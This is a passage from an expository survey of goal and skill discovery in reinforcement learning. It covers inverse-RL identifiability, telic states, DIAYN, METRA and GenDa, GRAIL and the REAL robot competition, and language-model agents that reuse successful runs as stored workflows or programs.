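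Once the agent reached reliably, the hand's previous position was usually close to the object, so the agent could easily have learned that by-product as the goal instead of the object's position. It still picked out the object, probably helped by the random variation in its movements. But the researchers had already extracted both positions from the camera image and decided that the goal would have two dimensions, so the agent only had to find the right numbers among six.

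### Infinitely many goals for one reward

In the example of the telescopic arm, the third step had to choose between many possible answers. Let *s* be the total extension *a*₁ + *a*₂, and suppose that *h* = *px* and *f* = *qs*. Any positive *p* and *q* will do if *pq* = 1, because *e*_c and *e*_a can make up the difference:

| *p* | *q* | Extension at which *h* = *f* | *e*_c | *e*_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
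| 1 | 1 | *x* | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4*x* | 3*x*² | −0.75*s*² |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25*x* | −0.75*x*² | 3*s*² |

Every row gives the same rewards, but a robot that used the second row and tried to make *f* equal *h* would extend its arm to four times the distance of the pad. Rolf and Asada prove that every reward function allows such alternatives. They therefore prefer the answer with the smallest leftover terms, so that the distance to the goal accounts for as much of the reward as possible.

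This rule finds the pad here, but it can fail if effort also matters. Suppose extending the arm costs *s*², so that the reward becomes −(*x* − *s*)² − *s*². The best extension is now half the distance to the pad, and two descriptions fit perfectly:

- The pad is the goal, and effort stops the robot halfway: −(*x* − *s*)² − *s*².
- The halfway point is the goal, and effort costs nothing: −2(*x*/2 − *s*)² − *x*²/2.

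With all distances in metres, the leftover term has a size of 2 in the first description and 0.5 in the second, so the rule selects the halfway point. If the robot instead records its arm extensions in centimetres, the size of the effort term drops to 0.0002 and the rule selects the pad. The choice of goal therefore depends on the units, and it affects what the robot does later. If someone oils the arm so that moving it takes no effort, a robot whose goal is the pad will extend its arm all the way, but one whose goal is the halfway point will not.

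The method even finds goals where there are none by Rolf and Asada's own definition. They argue that the bilinear model doesn't represent goals because its scores have no upper limit. The reward 2*xs* is one such score, since it keeps growing as the arm extends. Yet it equals −(*x* − *s*)² + *x*² + *s*², so reaching the pad appears to be a goal. Being able to write an agent's reward in this form is therefore not evidence that the agent has a goal. Large leftover terms suggest that the supposed goal explains little.

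### Many rewards for one behaviour

Rolf and Asada's agent has access to its own rewards. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour has to infer them, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identify a key problem they call degeneracy, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest example. A reward function that gives every action the same reward makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

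The problem goes well beyond these special cases, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show. They consider an agent that usually picks the better actions but gets a small bonus for being unpredictable, so it sometimes picks the others too. The observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action and where each action leads. According to their theorem, the observer can choose any value *v*(*s*) for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both these values and the behaviour:

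*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a*|*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)] + *v*(*s*)

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, λ sets the size of the bonus, and E[*v*(*s*′)] is the average value of the next state.

For example, suppose a robot is either in a corridor or on a charging plate, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. It moves from the corridor to the plate 90% of the time, and once on the plate it stays 90% of the time. Let λ be 1, γ be 0.9 and the value of the corridor be 0. Three different values for the plate give these rewards:

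| Action | How often | Reward if *v*(plate) = 0 | Reward if *v*(plate) = 10 | Reward if *v*(plate) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move onto the plate | 90% | −0.1 | −9.1 | 8.9 |
| Stay in the corridor | 10% | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Stay on the plate | 90% | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Leave the plate | 10% | −2.3 | 7.7 | −12.3 |

All three reward functions produce the same behaviour. If the plate's value is 10, the robot loses 9.1 by moving onto it and could gain 7.7 by leaving, but it usually stays because staying is worth 9.9 in the long run. If the plate's value is −10, the robot gains 8.9 by moving onto it and then stays to avoid a loss of 12.3. We can't tell from its behaviour whether moving onto the plate is rewarded or penalised.

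Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, states the general rule. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour in this kind of agent if and only if their difference has the form

Φ(*s*) − γE[Φ(*s*′)]

where Φ assigns any number to each state. The difference works like a deposit that the agent pays on entering a state and gets back on leaving. More observations of the same kind can't reveal it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

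Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards, but the behaviour provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* rewards undetermined, or two of the four in this example.

### What would narrow down the answer

Economists often fix the reward for one action in each state at zero, which Kang describes as a normalisation. If the reward for staying put is always 0, the reward must be about 22 for moving onto the plate and about −22 for leaving it. This answer is unique only because of the convention. If the robot needs to charge, its reward may well come from staying on the plate, where the convention sets the reward to 0.

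Changing the environment provides evidence about which reward function is right. Suppose someone puts a fence around the plate, so that the robot stays on it even when it tries to leave, and the rewards for trying remain the same. Once the robot has adapted, the reward function for a plate value of 0 predicts that it will try to leave 10% of the time. The function for a value of 10 predicts that it will try 99.9% of the time, and the function for −10 predicts that it will almost never try.

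Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant when it is observed in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discounts in the same environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a person whose unknown preferences add to the known reward of each task. If two sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour in every possible task, they differ only by a constant.

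A unique answer isn't always necessary. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it makes no difference which reward function we choose if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. A robot that never leaves its corridor and plate could use any of the three reward functions above, but the differences matter once it moves to another building.

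An agent with needs avoids much of this problem because it can read its own drives and doesn't have to infer its rewards from its actions. It still has to decide which goal explains those rewards.

### When the goal comes first

Latent Goal Analysis looks for a goal in experiences that the agent has already described using certain features. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) instead hold that the goal comes first and determines which experiences count as the same. They follow Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who argued that we group things by the purpose they serve. We call various objects cups because we can drink from them, not because they are fundamentally alike.

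In their theory, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and each policy produces a probability distribution over experiences. For any two distributions, a goal specifies which one the agent prefers or whether it is indifferent. A telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a class of distributions between which the agent is indifferent.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) give the example of someone choosing between six routes from home to a park. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six routes belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the same six routes split into two telic states, one for those that pass a café and one for those that don't.

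Real agents can't detect very small differences, so the researchers allow some tolerance, but then policies may not fall into clear classes. Suppose three policies reach the park 80%, 88% and 96% of the time, and the agent ignores differences of up to 10 percentage points. The 88% policy is then equivalent to both of the others, but they aren't equivalent to each other. Setting fixed boundaries avoids this problem, and the researchers do so in their main worked example.

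In the 2023 paper, researchers also tried to infer goals from behaviour. Rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells, which differed in how much sugar water they delivered and how soon. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long delays, and right minus left pokes. They found the weights that gave the rat's actual record the highest score. The real rats had larger weights for large amounts and short delays than simulated rats that chose at random.

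To get a definite answer, the researchers had to choose these three features and require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. The best weights are then proportional to the average differences. For example, if a rat gets six more large amounts than small ones and eight more short delays than long ones per 100 trials, with no preference for either side, the weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. A rat that cared only about the amount but often got short delays by accident would also appear to want short delays. Inferring that it does would be the same kind of mistake as treating Clear(A) as a goal in the blocks world.

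### What the learning algorithm does

Amir and colleagues describe how an agent could learn to reach a telic state. It finds the distribution in that state that is closest to what its current policy produces, then adjusts the policy towards it:

θ ← θ − η∇*D*(*P*\* ‖ *P*_θ)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and η sets the size of the adjustment. *P*_θ is the distribution of experiences that the policy produces, and *P*\* is the distribution closest to it in the desired telic state. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and ∇ gives the direction in which *D* increases fastest.

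For example, suppose a walker passes the café on 20% of walks and the desired telic state requires 70%. In the closest distribution that meets this requirement, each café route is 3.5 times as likely and the other routes are less likely. The proportions within each group stay the same. The update moves the policy towards this distribution.

A telic state may be too far from the agent's current behaviour to reach in one update. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, therefore propose an algorithm that adds intermediate telic states. It takes a goal, a starting policy and a limit on how much the policy can change at once. If it can't reach some telic state, it adds one ranked between the starting point and the target.

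They illustrate this with an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and prefers to finish near position 2 rather than near −2. They report that moving the target to 2.5 makes it unreachable until the algorithm adds an intermediate state. By their published formulas, however, the agent could still reach the new target within the limit of 1 bit per step, because steps with a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.6 would be enough and would use only 0.28 bits each. The example therefore explains the procedure without showing that it was needed.

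Both procedures require a goal as input, so neither discovers an initial one. One produces a policy for reaching a desired telic state, and the other refines the goal.

### Does grouping successes presuppose the goal?

If the goal determines which experiences count as the same, an agent seems unable to discover its goal by grouping similar experiences, because it would need the goal to form the groups.

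Amir and colleagues discuss a related circularity. An agent might choose the most valuable goal, but its goals are supposed to determine what is valuable. A higher-level preference for certain goals would need a further preference to justify it, and so on. They suggest choosing goals by properties that are useful whatever the agent wants, such as whether the agent can reach every telic state. This could rule out impractical goals, but it can't identify what the agent needs, since a robot may be able to reach a bookcase as easily as the charger it needs.

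A need is a better solution, because the agent can use it to sort experiences without referring to the goal. For example, the robot in room A could group its successful runs using only the rise in its battery level.

In Amir and colleagues' terms, the need is already a goal, since it ranks experiences in which the battery charges above those in which it doesn't. They are right that the grouping presupposes a preference, but it doesn't presuppose the goal the robot is looking for, which is a set of states it can recognise and try to reach. This fits Rolf and Asada's distinction, in which the need determines what the robot wants and the goal describes where to get it. The chain of preferences ends at the need because the designer built it in. That doesn't explain why the robot should have this need rather than another, but the robot can find its charger without an explanation.

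The need only partly determines the grouping. Someone still has to decide whether a 1% rise in battery level counts as a success, and how much of the preceding behaviour belongs to the run. Even with a perfect grouping, there can be more than one way to describe the group, as in the earlier choice between "on the plate" and "in room A".

The right grouping also depends on which need is active. If the robot also needs company, it should sort the same runs by whether it met someone. It therefore has to keep the original recordings, because a summary of only what mattered for charging may leave out the people it passed.

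## Skills and goals learned with no need to satisfy

An agent with neither a need nor a task reward can't sort its runs by success, so it must use some other signal to decide which behaviour to practise. It might prefer behaviour that looks different from its other behaviour, takes it a long way, or is improving with practice. Even with no need to satisfy, such agents can learn to run, flip and push objects around.

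### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN that rewards an agent for behaving in distinguishable ways. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a label *z* at random from a fixed list and keep it for the whole run.
2. Let the policy choose actions based on the state and the label.
3. Have a classifier guess the label from each state the agent visits.
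4. Reward the agent for states in which the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and train the classifier on the correct answers.

The reward in state *s* is

*r* = ln *q*(*z*|*s*) − ln *p*(*z*)

where *q*(*z*|*s*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and *p*(*z*) is the chance of drawing that label in the first place. Each label thereby comes to stand for a skill. The classifier looks at states rather than actions because some actions make no visible difference. An observer can't tell how hard a gripper is squeezing a cup if the cup doesn't move.

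The full objective is to maximise

*H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*S*) + *H*(*A*|*S*, *Z*)

where *H* is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when all labels are equally likely, which the researchers ensure by fixing the draw. An earlier method learned how often to draw each label and soon used only a handful, a relative of the option collapse seen in Option-Critic. The second term is the uncertainty about the label once the state is known. The first two terms together are the mutual information between labels and states, meaning how much the state reveals about the label. The third term rewards the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. A skill that includes many random moves has to stay well away from the others, or it will stray into states where the classifier confuses them.

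Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has two labels. At first it wanders the same way under both, so the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5 and the reward is 0. Then, by chance, 8 of its 10 visits to the left end happen under label 1. The classifier learns to give label 1 a probability of 0.8 there. The reward at the left end is now ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47, under label 1 and −0.92 under label 2. The robot therefore goes left more often under label 1 and right more often under label 2, which makes the classifier more certain. Once the two skills stay in separate halves of the corridor, the reward in every state away from the middle is ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two labels.

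Eysenbach and colleagues prove that dividing a simple grid evenly between two skills is optimal if we ignore the term for random actions. With that term, the agent also prefers short borders, because next to a border it can't move freely without crossing into the other skill's territory. In the earlier grid with two small rooms, a border at the doorway crosses one connection between squares, while a border through the middle of a room crosses three. The agent would therefore tend to learn one skill for each room, with the border at the bottleneck, even though it never searches for bottlenecks.

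### Running, flipping and falling over

DIAYN learned skills on several simulated bodies without any task reward. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper, which has one leg, learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. In two classic control problems, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, some of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

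The classifier also provides something like a goal for each label, the set of states to which it assigns that label with high confidence. But the agent gets as much reward for falling over as for running if the classifier can recognise both.

The skills can also differ in trivial ways. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference between states is enough to tell two skills apart, and they rely on random actions to push the skills further apart. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue that methods based on mutual information still tend to produce simple, static behaviour that covers little of the environment. Because mutual information doesn't depend on distance, two postures that differ by a centimetre can be as easy to classify as two positions at opposite ends of a building, so the agent has little reason to leave the spot where it started.

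### Rewarding distance in steps

METRA replaces the classifier with a map φ, which places every state at a point in a space with few dimensions. The label *z* becomes a direction in this space. For a step from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives

*r* = (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*

which measures how far the step took it in that direction. The method learns the map and the policy together, under the condition that states one step apart must lie no more than 1 apart on the map. Two points on the map can therefore never be further apart than the number of steps it takes to get from one state to the other. Over a whole run, the intermediate positions cancel out, and the total reward is simply the agent's overall displacement in direction *z*.

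Two invented pairs of skills illustrate the difference from DIAYN. Each skill lasts ten steps, and the totals leave out DIAYN's bonus for random actions.

| Pair of skills | Total reward in DIAYN | Total reward in METRA |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the camera one notch left or right, then stand still | 6.9 | At most 1 |
| Roll ten squares left or right | 6.9 | Up to 10 |

Counting the steps between states also works for images. The pixel difference between two images is a poor measure of how hard it is to get from one to the other, and a method that maximised ordinary distance between states failed when it had to learn from pixels.

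Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. For three of the robots, the agent saw only small camera images. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in many directions from images alone. Methods that simply seek novelty did badly even with the ant, whose state has just 29 numbers, because they could keep finding new combinations of joint angles indefinitely without travelling far.

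The learned map also lets a user specify a goal after training. To reach a state *g* from *s*, the agent sets *z* to the direction from φ(*s*) to φ(*g*) and acts on it, with no further learning. On five goal-reaching tasks, this worked better than LEXA, which Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre later extended with a language model.

The designers coloured the floor to help the image-based robots work out their location from the picture. Most of the tests also suited METRA, because they measured how much ground the robot covered, which METRA's reward favours in these environments.

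A much older method uses a reward of nearly the same form. Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, recorded how an agent's features changed from step to step and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change. Each direction becomes a reward for moving along it, and the option learned from that reward ends when the agent can gain no more. In 2017, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling derived the directions from the map of transitions between states and called the resulting options eigenoptions. In a corridor of five squares, the first direction gives the squares the values −0.60, −0.37, 0, 0.37 and 0.60, so one option leads to the right end and its opposite leads to the left. The next direction gives 0.51, −0.20, −0.63, −0.20 and 0.51, so one option leads to an end and its opposite leads to the middle. The options therefore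 work over different distances, which helps the agent explore. Later versions learned eigenoptions from images. As with METRA, the shape of the environment determines every option, regardless of what the agent needs.

### What METRA's reward leaves out

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that a reward for displacement produces skills that move through the state space as fast as possible, which may not be desirable. Its method gradually switches to an objective that also controls the speed of each skill. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) explains that the reward also conflicts with learning repetitive movements when the agent senses only its own body. A robot that waves its arm and returns to its starting posture has zero displacement, so the wave earns no reward. If the robot can sense its position in the world, it can keep increasing its reward by travelling, because position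 has no upper limit.

By the same arithmetic, a robot would learn to drive over its charger without stopping. If the charging plate is four squares along a corridor of ten, stopping there earns 4 and rolling on to the far wall earns 10. Park, Rybkin and Levine found that METRA learned some static postures when they used a list of separate labels instead of continuous directions, but nothing in the reward favours a useful place to stop.

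They also describe the map as limited because its distances are the same in both directions, whereas some changes are easy to make and hard to undo. A robot might knock a can off a shelf in a moment but need a long time to put it back. The map has to use the shorter of the two distances.

### Skills tied to their starting point

In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) identified two more problems with METRA and built a successor, GenDa, to address them.

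The first problem is that a label changes its meaning during training. Label *z* might lead north early on and east later, but the agent's stored runs still carry the old label. GenDa relabels each stored run according to the direction it actually took:

*z* = (φ(*s*_T) − φ(*s*₀)) / ‖φ(*s*_T) − φ(*s*₀)‖

where *s*₀ is the first state of the run and *s*_T the last. An extra term keeps the directions spread out, since otherwise the map could satisfy the objective by shrinking all states into a small region. This relabelling groups runs by their effect. Two runs that moved the agent in the same direction on the map get the same label, however the agent's legs moved. The designer has decided in advance that the effect to group by is displacement.

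The second problem is a by-product of how METRA was trained. Every training run began at the same place, and the policy received its absolute position as an input. It therefore learned to walk east from that place, which doesn't guarantee that it can walk east from anywhere else. Before passing the state to the policy, GenDa filters out whatever the map already represents, mainly location.

Park, Oh and colleagues tested this by freezing the skills and training a second policy to choose among them, rewarding it only for reaching a goal. The comparison includes Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), a 2025 method derived from a mutual-information analysis of METRA, as *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains.

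| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped, usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, random start | 0% | 0% | 53% |

METRA's humanoid succeeded about half the time from its usual start and almost never from a random one. Measuring how much ground the skills covered from the usual start would not have revealed this. In a separate test, GenDa without its filter covered a lot of ground during training but performed poorly when the start changed.

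The filter helped with images too. When the researchers changed the background to a plain colour, the quadruped kept 81% of its coverage with the filter and 41% without it. Colour gradients reduced these figures to 62% and 23%, so the skills still depended partly on the background.

GenDa inherits METRA's preference for large movements. Park, Oh and colleagues say this hinders the small, precise movements needed to handle objects. They assume that each run contains only one skill, an assumption that fails if the agent changes direction halfway through.

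### Making goals of accidental effects

A robot can also treat the effects it happens to cause as goals. Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016) built such a system, called GRAIL (unrelated to the 2026 system of the same name, which infers the goals of other agents). When the robot detects a change in its surroundings, it stores the change as a goal. It then chooses a stored goal, tries to reproduce it, and rewards itself if the result matches the stored change.

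The robot needs some way to decide which goal to practise. A common answer is learning progress, the rate at which its ability to reach a goal is changing. Suppose a robot has found three lights and has tried to switch on each of them 40 times:

| Light | Successes in attempts 1–20 | Successes in attempts 21–40 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within easy reach | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| At arm's length | 4 | 11 | 35 percentage points |
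| Too far away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should practise on the second light, because it has mastered the first and can't learn the third. A robot that simply preferred difficult goals would waste its time on the third. Some versions use the size of the change in skill, whether up or down, so the robot also returns to a goal it has begun to forget. GRAIL uses a related measure, favouring goals for which the robot's predictions of its own success are still improving.

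In four experiments, a simulated iCub humanoid robot discovered that touching certain spheres made them light up, and it learned to reach for them. The researchers gave it no list of goals and no reward for touching spheres, but they had built a world in which the lights were the effects to find. In a kitchen, a robot would also cause shadows, noises and crumbs, and GRAIL's rule would make a goal of any of these that the robot's sensors could detect.

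Like novelty, learning progress fades with experience, so the robot would stop pursuing a light that marked its charger once it could reach the light reliably. The fruit-sorting robot dropped its scale goal for the same reason.

### A competition in free play

The project behind GRAIL's line of research also created a competition, REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning), to test whether free play prepares a robot for later tasks. The robot is a simulated arm with a gripper and a camera, next to a table with a shelf. In the first phase, it plays with objects without any reward or instructions. In the second, it has to recreate arrangements shown in images that neither it nor its programmers have seen before.

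Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-2019*, report that the first edition of the competition attracted 75 subscribers and 6 finalists and proved very hard. The best score after the first round was 0.235, from controllers that stood still. The organisers explain in *Round 1 Completed*, a post on the host site AIcrowd, that leaving the objects alone was better than pushing them at random in many of the test goals. A robot that moved at random scored about 0.100. One team reached 0.134 with a controller that neither stood still nor moved at random, but only after the deadline. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page lists graded submissions from two teams at exactly 0.235, the score for standing still.

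Entrants struggled even with extra help. One team said the task was challenging even when the simulator supplied the exact outline of each object. Its best learned outlines relied on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second round was supposed to prohibit both kinds of help, but the organisers agreed to rank entries that used them separately because the original challenge had proved too hard.

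For the 2020 edition, they allowed simplifications in the first round from the start. As AIcrowd's *welcome to real robots 2020* sets out, a robot could receive the positions of the objects or use a ready-made pushing movement. The play phase lasted 15 million time steps, about 21 hours of real time, and 50 test images followed. The score for each object is

e^(−*cd*)

where *d* is its final distance from the target and *c* is set so that a distance of 10 cm scores 0.25. An object in exactly the right place scores 1, and one 5 cm away scores 0.5.

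In *An open-ended learning architecture to face the REAL 2020 simulated robot competition*, Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) built a system for this test as an example for entrants. They later developed it into a family of systems called REAL-X. During play, the robot stores each action with images from before and after it. A neural network compresses the images into a few numbers. In the test, the robot searches for a chain of stored actions that leads from the current image to the target.

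To build a chain, the robot must decide when two states are similar enough to count as the same. REAL-X takes its thresholds from the changes the robot's own actions have caused, starting with the smallest and trying larger ones until it finds a plan. This method scored 0.216, about the same as the 0.212 scored with the best threshold the researchers found by hand. Badly chosen thresholds scored as little as 0.040. The robot therefore forms its own perceptual classes, grouping states by the differences its actions can make.

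These are the best REAL-X scores with a single object, where the maximum is 1:

| What the robot had | Random actions | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions and the ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.216 |
| Camera images and the ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.234 |
| Camera images and control of its joints | 0.038 | 0.149 |

The robot scored no lower when it learned from images than when it received the object's position. Without the ready-made push, its score fell by more than a third. The push can't lift anything onto the shelf or reach an object there, so a robot using it could achieve only the 25 goals that lay flat on the table. If the other 25 goals contributed almost nothing, the robot scored about 0.47 on the flat ones, roughly what it would get for leaving the object 5 cm from its target each time. With two objects, the score fell to 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions, even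 though the maximum had risen to 2. The 2019 scores aren't comparable because random actions scored about five times as much in that edition.

Cartoni and colleagues also tried to make the robot's play more purposeful. Random pushes moved the object only about one time in six. In one version of REAL-X, a network predicted which actions would change something, and the robot chose from those. By the end of the play phase, about half of its actions moved the object, but its score rose only from 0.222 to 0.234. Most of the improvement from play came in the first 2,000 actions, and the score levelled off after about 8,000. More pushes of the same kind didn't help because the robot needed more precise movements and ways of getting objects onto the shelf, and a signal that rewards any change can't direct it towards those specifically.

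### Is a broad repertoire enough?

All of these systems reward behaviour regardless of whether it is useful or whether anyone, including the agent, wants it. DIAYN rewards falling over because it is distinct from other behaviour, METRA would reward driving past a charger because it takes the agent far, and GRAIL's rule would reward making crumbs because the agent can do it repeatedly.

Researchers would mostly accept that and reply that the skills are preparation. An agent with a broad repertoire can learn a later task faster because it only has to find out which skills to use. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by picking the DIAYN skill that earned the most task reward and training it further. The half-cheetah, hopper and ant learned their tasks faster this way than from scratch. Choosing among skills also helped the half-cheetah jump hurdles and the ant visit five points in order, tasks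 on which several standard methods did poorly.

As with options in general, the training saved on later tasks has to be at least as much as the training needed for discovery. Eysenbach and colleagues left the earlier training out of their comparison, assuming it was free or would be shared by many tasks. In Park, Oh and colleagues' tests, GenDa's humanoid needed only 20,000 steps to learn to use its skills for a new task, but it had taken between 2 million and 10 million steps to acquire them.

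The repertoire must also contain something close to what the task requires. When Eysenbach and colleagues had the half-cheetah imitate an expert, it could stand upright, flip and fall on its face, but it couldn't do a handstand because none of its skills was similar enough. Most of the tests on which METRA and GenDa do well involve travelling to a place, which is what their skills do. Klissarov and colleagues warn that skills that don't fit the environment can make exploration worse than having no skills.

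Telling the agent what matters can improve the fit. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave the classifier only the ant's centre of mass, the skills became ways of moving around, and the ant did better at visiting its five points. But this brings back some of the designer's knowledge that the method was meant to avoid. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* takes another approach. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns skills while pursuing the task rather than in a separate phase. Its choices determine the experience from which it learns new options, and those options change what it can choose next.

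A need could play a similar part for the robot in room A. Suppose it had first learned METRA's map of the room by driving in every direction. Some of those runs would have crossed the charging plate, briefly raising the battery reading. The robot could mark those states as its goal and use the map to steer there whenever its battery ran low, without learning the route from scratch. None of these experiments tested this combination, because none gave the agent a need.

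## Language-model agents that reuse successful runs

A large language model can also act as an agent. A program gives it a task and a text description of the current screen, and the model writes the next action, such as clicking a link. Such an agent normally starts each task from scratch, even if it has just solved a very similar one. Several research groups have therefore built agents that save their successful runs and turn the reusable parts into named routines.

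### Workflows stored as text

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built an early agent of this kind for web browsing. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded. If so, the model extracts shorter routines from it and adds them to the agent's memory as text. Each routine, called a workflow, has a description of what it achieves and a list of steps. The researchers instruct the model to choose steps likely to recur in other tasks and to replace specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".

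Workflows can build on one another. On a map website, the agent first learned to "find a place by its name". It later used those steps to begin a longer workflow, "get the zip code of a place", so the first workflow served as a subgoal.

The researchers tested the agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. It completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 33.0% for an agent that used workflows written by human experts. The best earlier agent without expert-written workflows completed 23.5%, or 15.0% when it received the same kind of page description as the new agent.

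However, a much simpler method did equally well, completing 35.6% of the tasks. It kept whole successful runs after removing duplicates and steps that could not work. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore seems to have come from remembering successful runs rather than from picking out their reusable parts.

### One routine from start to finish

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, store routines as programs that the agent can run. In one of their examples, the agent has to search a shop's customer reviews for the word "satisfied":

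1. **Attempt.** The agent clicks "Marketing" and "All Reviews", types "satisfied" into the search box, clicks "Search" and reports the answer, 2.
2. **Judge.** A language model decides whether the run solved the task, without access to the correct answer.
3. **Extract and name.** The model writes two short programs. `open_marketing_reviews` makes the first two clicks, and `search_reviews` searches for any given term.
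4. **Rewrite.** The model replaces the original clicks with calls to the new programs. It also deletes the last step, because otherwise the rewritten run would report the right answer even if the programs didn't work.
5. **Check.** The agent follows the rewritten steps and then finishes the task itself. It keeps the programs it used only if the judge accepts the new run and every call to a new program changed the page.
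6. **Reuse.** In later tasks, the agent can call either program as a single action.

The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acts as agent, judge and programmer. On WebArena, it produced these results:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No stored routines | 32.7% | 5.6 |
| Workflows stored as text | 36.3% | 5.9 |
| Programs that passed the check | 40.4% | 5.0 |

A further test on the shopping website showed that the check was important. The agent completed 32.6% of tasks with unchecked text routines and 39.0% with text versions of routines that had passed the check. Running the checked routines as programs raised the completion rate only to 40.1%.

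A program that worked on one website may fail on another. When the researchers moved the agent from the simulated shop to the website of the retailer Target, its program for finding products still worked, but its program for sorting them failed because Target uses a sidebar instead of a drop-down menu. Getting the same result took different clicks, much as the charging robot's movements from room A didn't lead to a charger in room B. The agent often recognised such mismatches and could write programs for the new site.

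In all these systems, a language model still chooses when to use a routine. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes a system that turns successful runs into a graph of steps. Ordinary software then executes the graph and calls a language model only at the steps that need one.

### Training an agent to write reusable routines

The systems above leave the language model unchanged. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to write and use routines. They describe their method, SAGE, in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*. They use AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 250 scenarios of three similar tasks each. Hand-written tests check the final state of the apps and score each task from 0 to 1.

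During training, the agent does two tasks from the same scenario in a row, and any programs it writes in the first are available in the second. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the test scores, the rewards are

*R*₁ = *r*₁ + 1, if both tasks succeed and the second uses a program from the first

*R*₂ = *r*₂ + 1, if the second task succeeds and uses a program from the first

Otherwise, each reward is just the test score. For example, the agent might write a program called `spotify_login` that looks up the user's password and logs in to the music app. If the agent completes the first task and then reuses the program to complete the second, it earns 2 for each task instead of 1. The reward for the first task therefore depends partly on whether the agent's programs are useful later.

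| Agent | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without routines | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| SAGE, tested without its stored routines | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |

The last row shows that the stored routines hardly affected the share of individual tasks completed. They mainly saved steps and made the agent more consistent across similar tasks. SAGE also relied on a stronger model. Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to imitate successful runs by Claude. Without this or any other preparation, it completed only 40.7% of the tasks.

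The benchmark's scenario labels grouped related tasks, so the agent didn't have to work out the groups itself. When the researchers removed the labels during testing and matched tasks by their wording, the agent still completed 60.1% of scenarios. Matching by wording was easy here because tasks in the same scenario have similar instructions. Choosing programs by how well their meaning matched the task reduced the completion rate to 56.0%.

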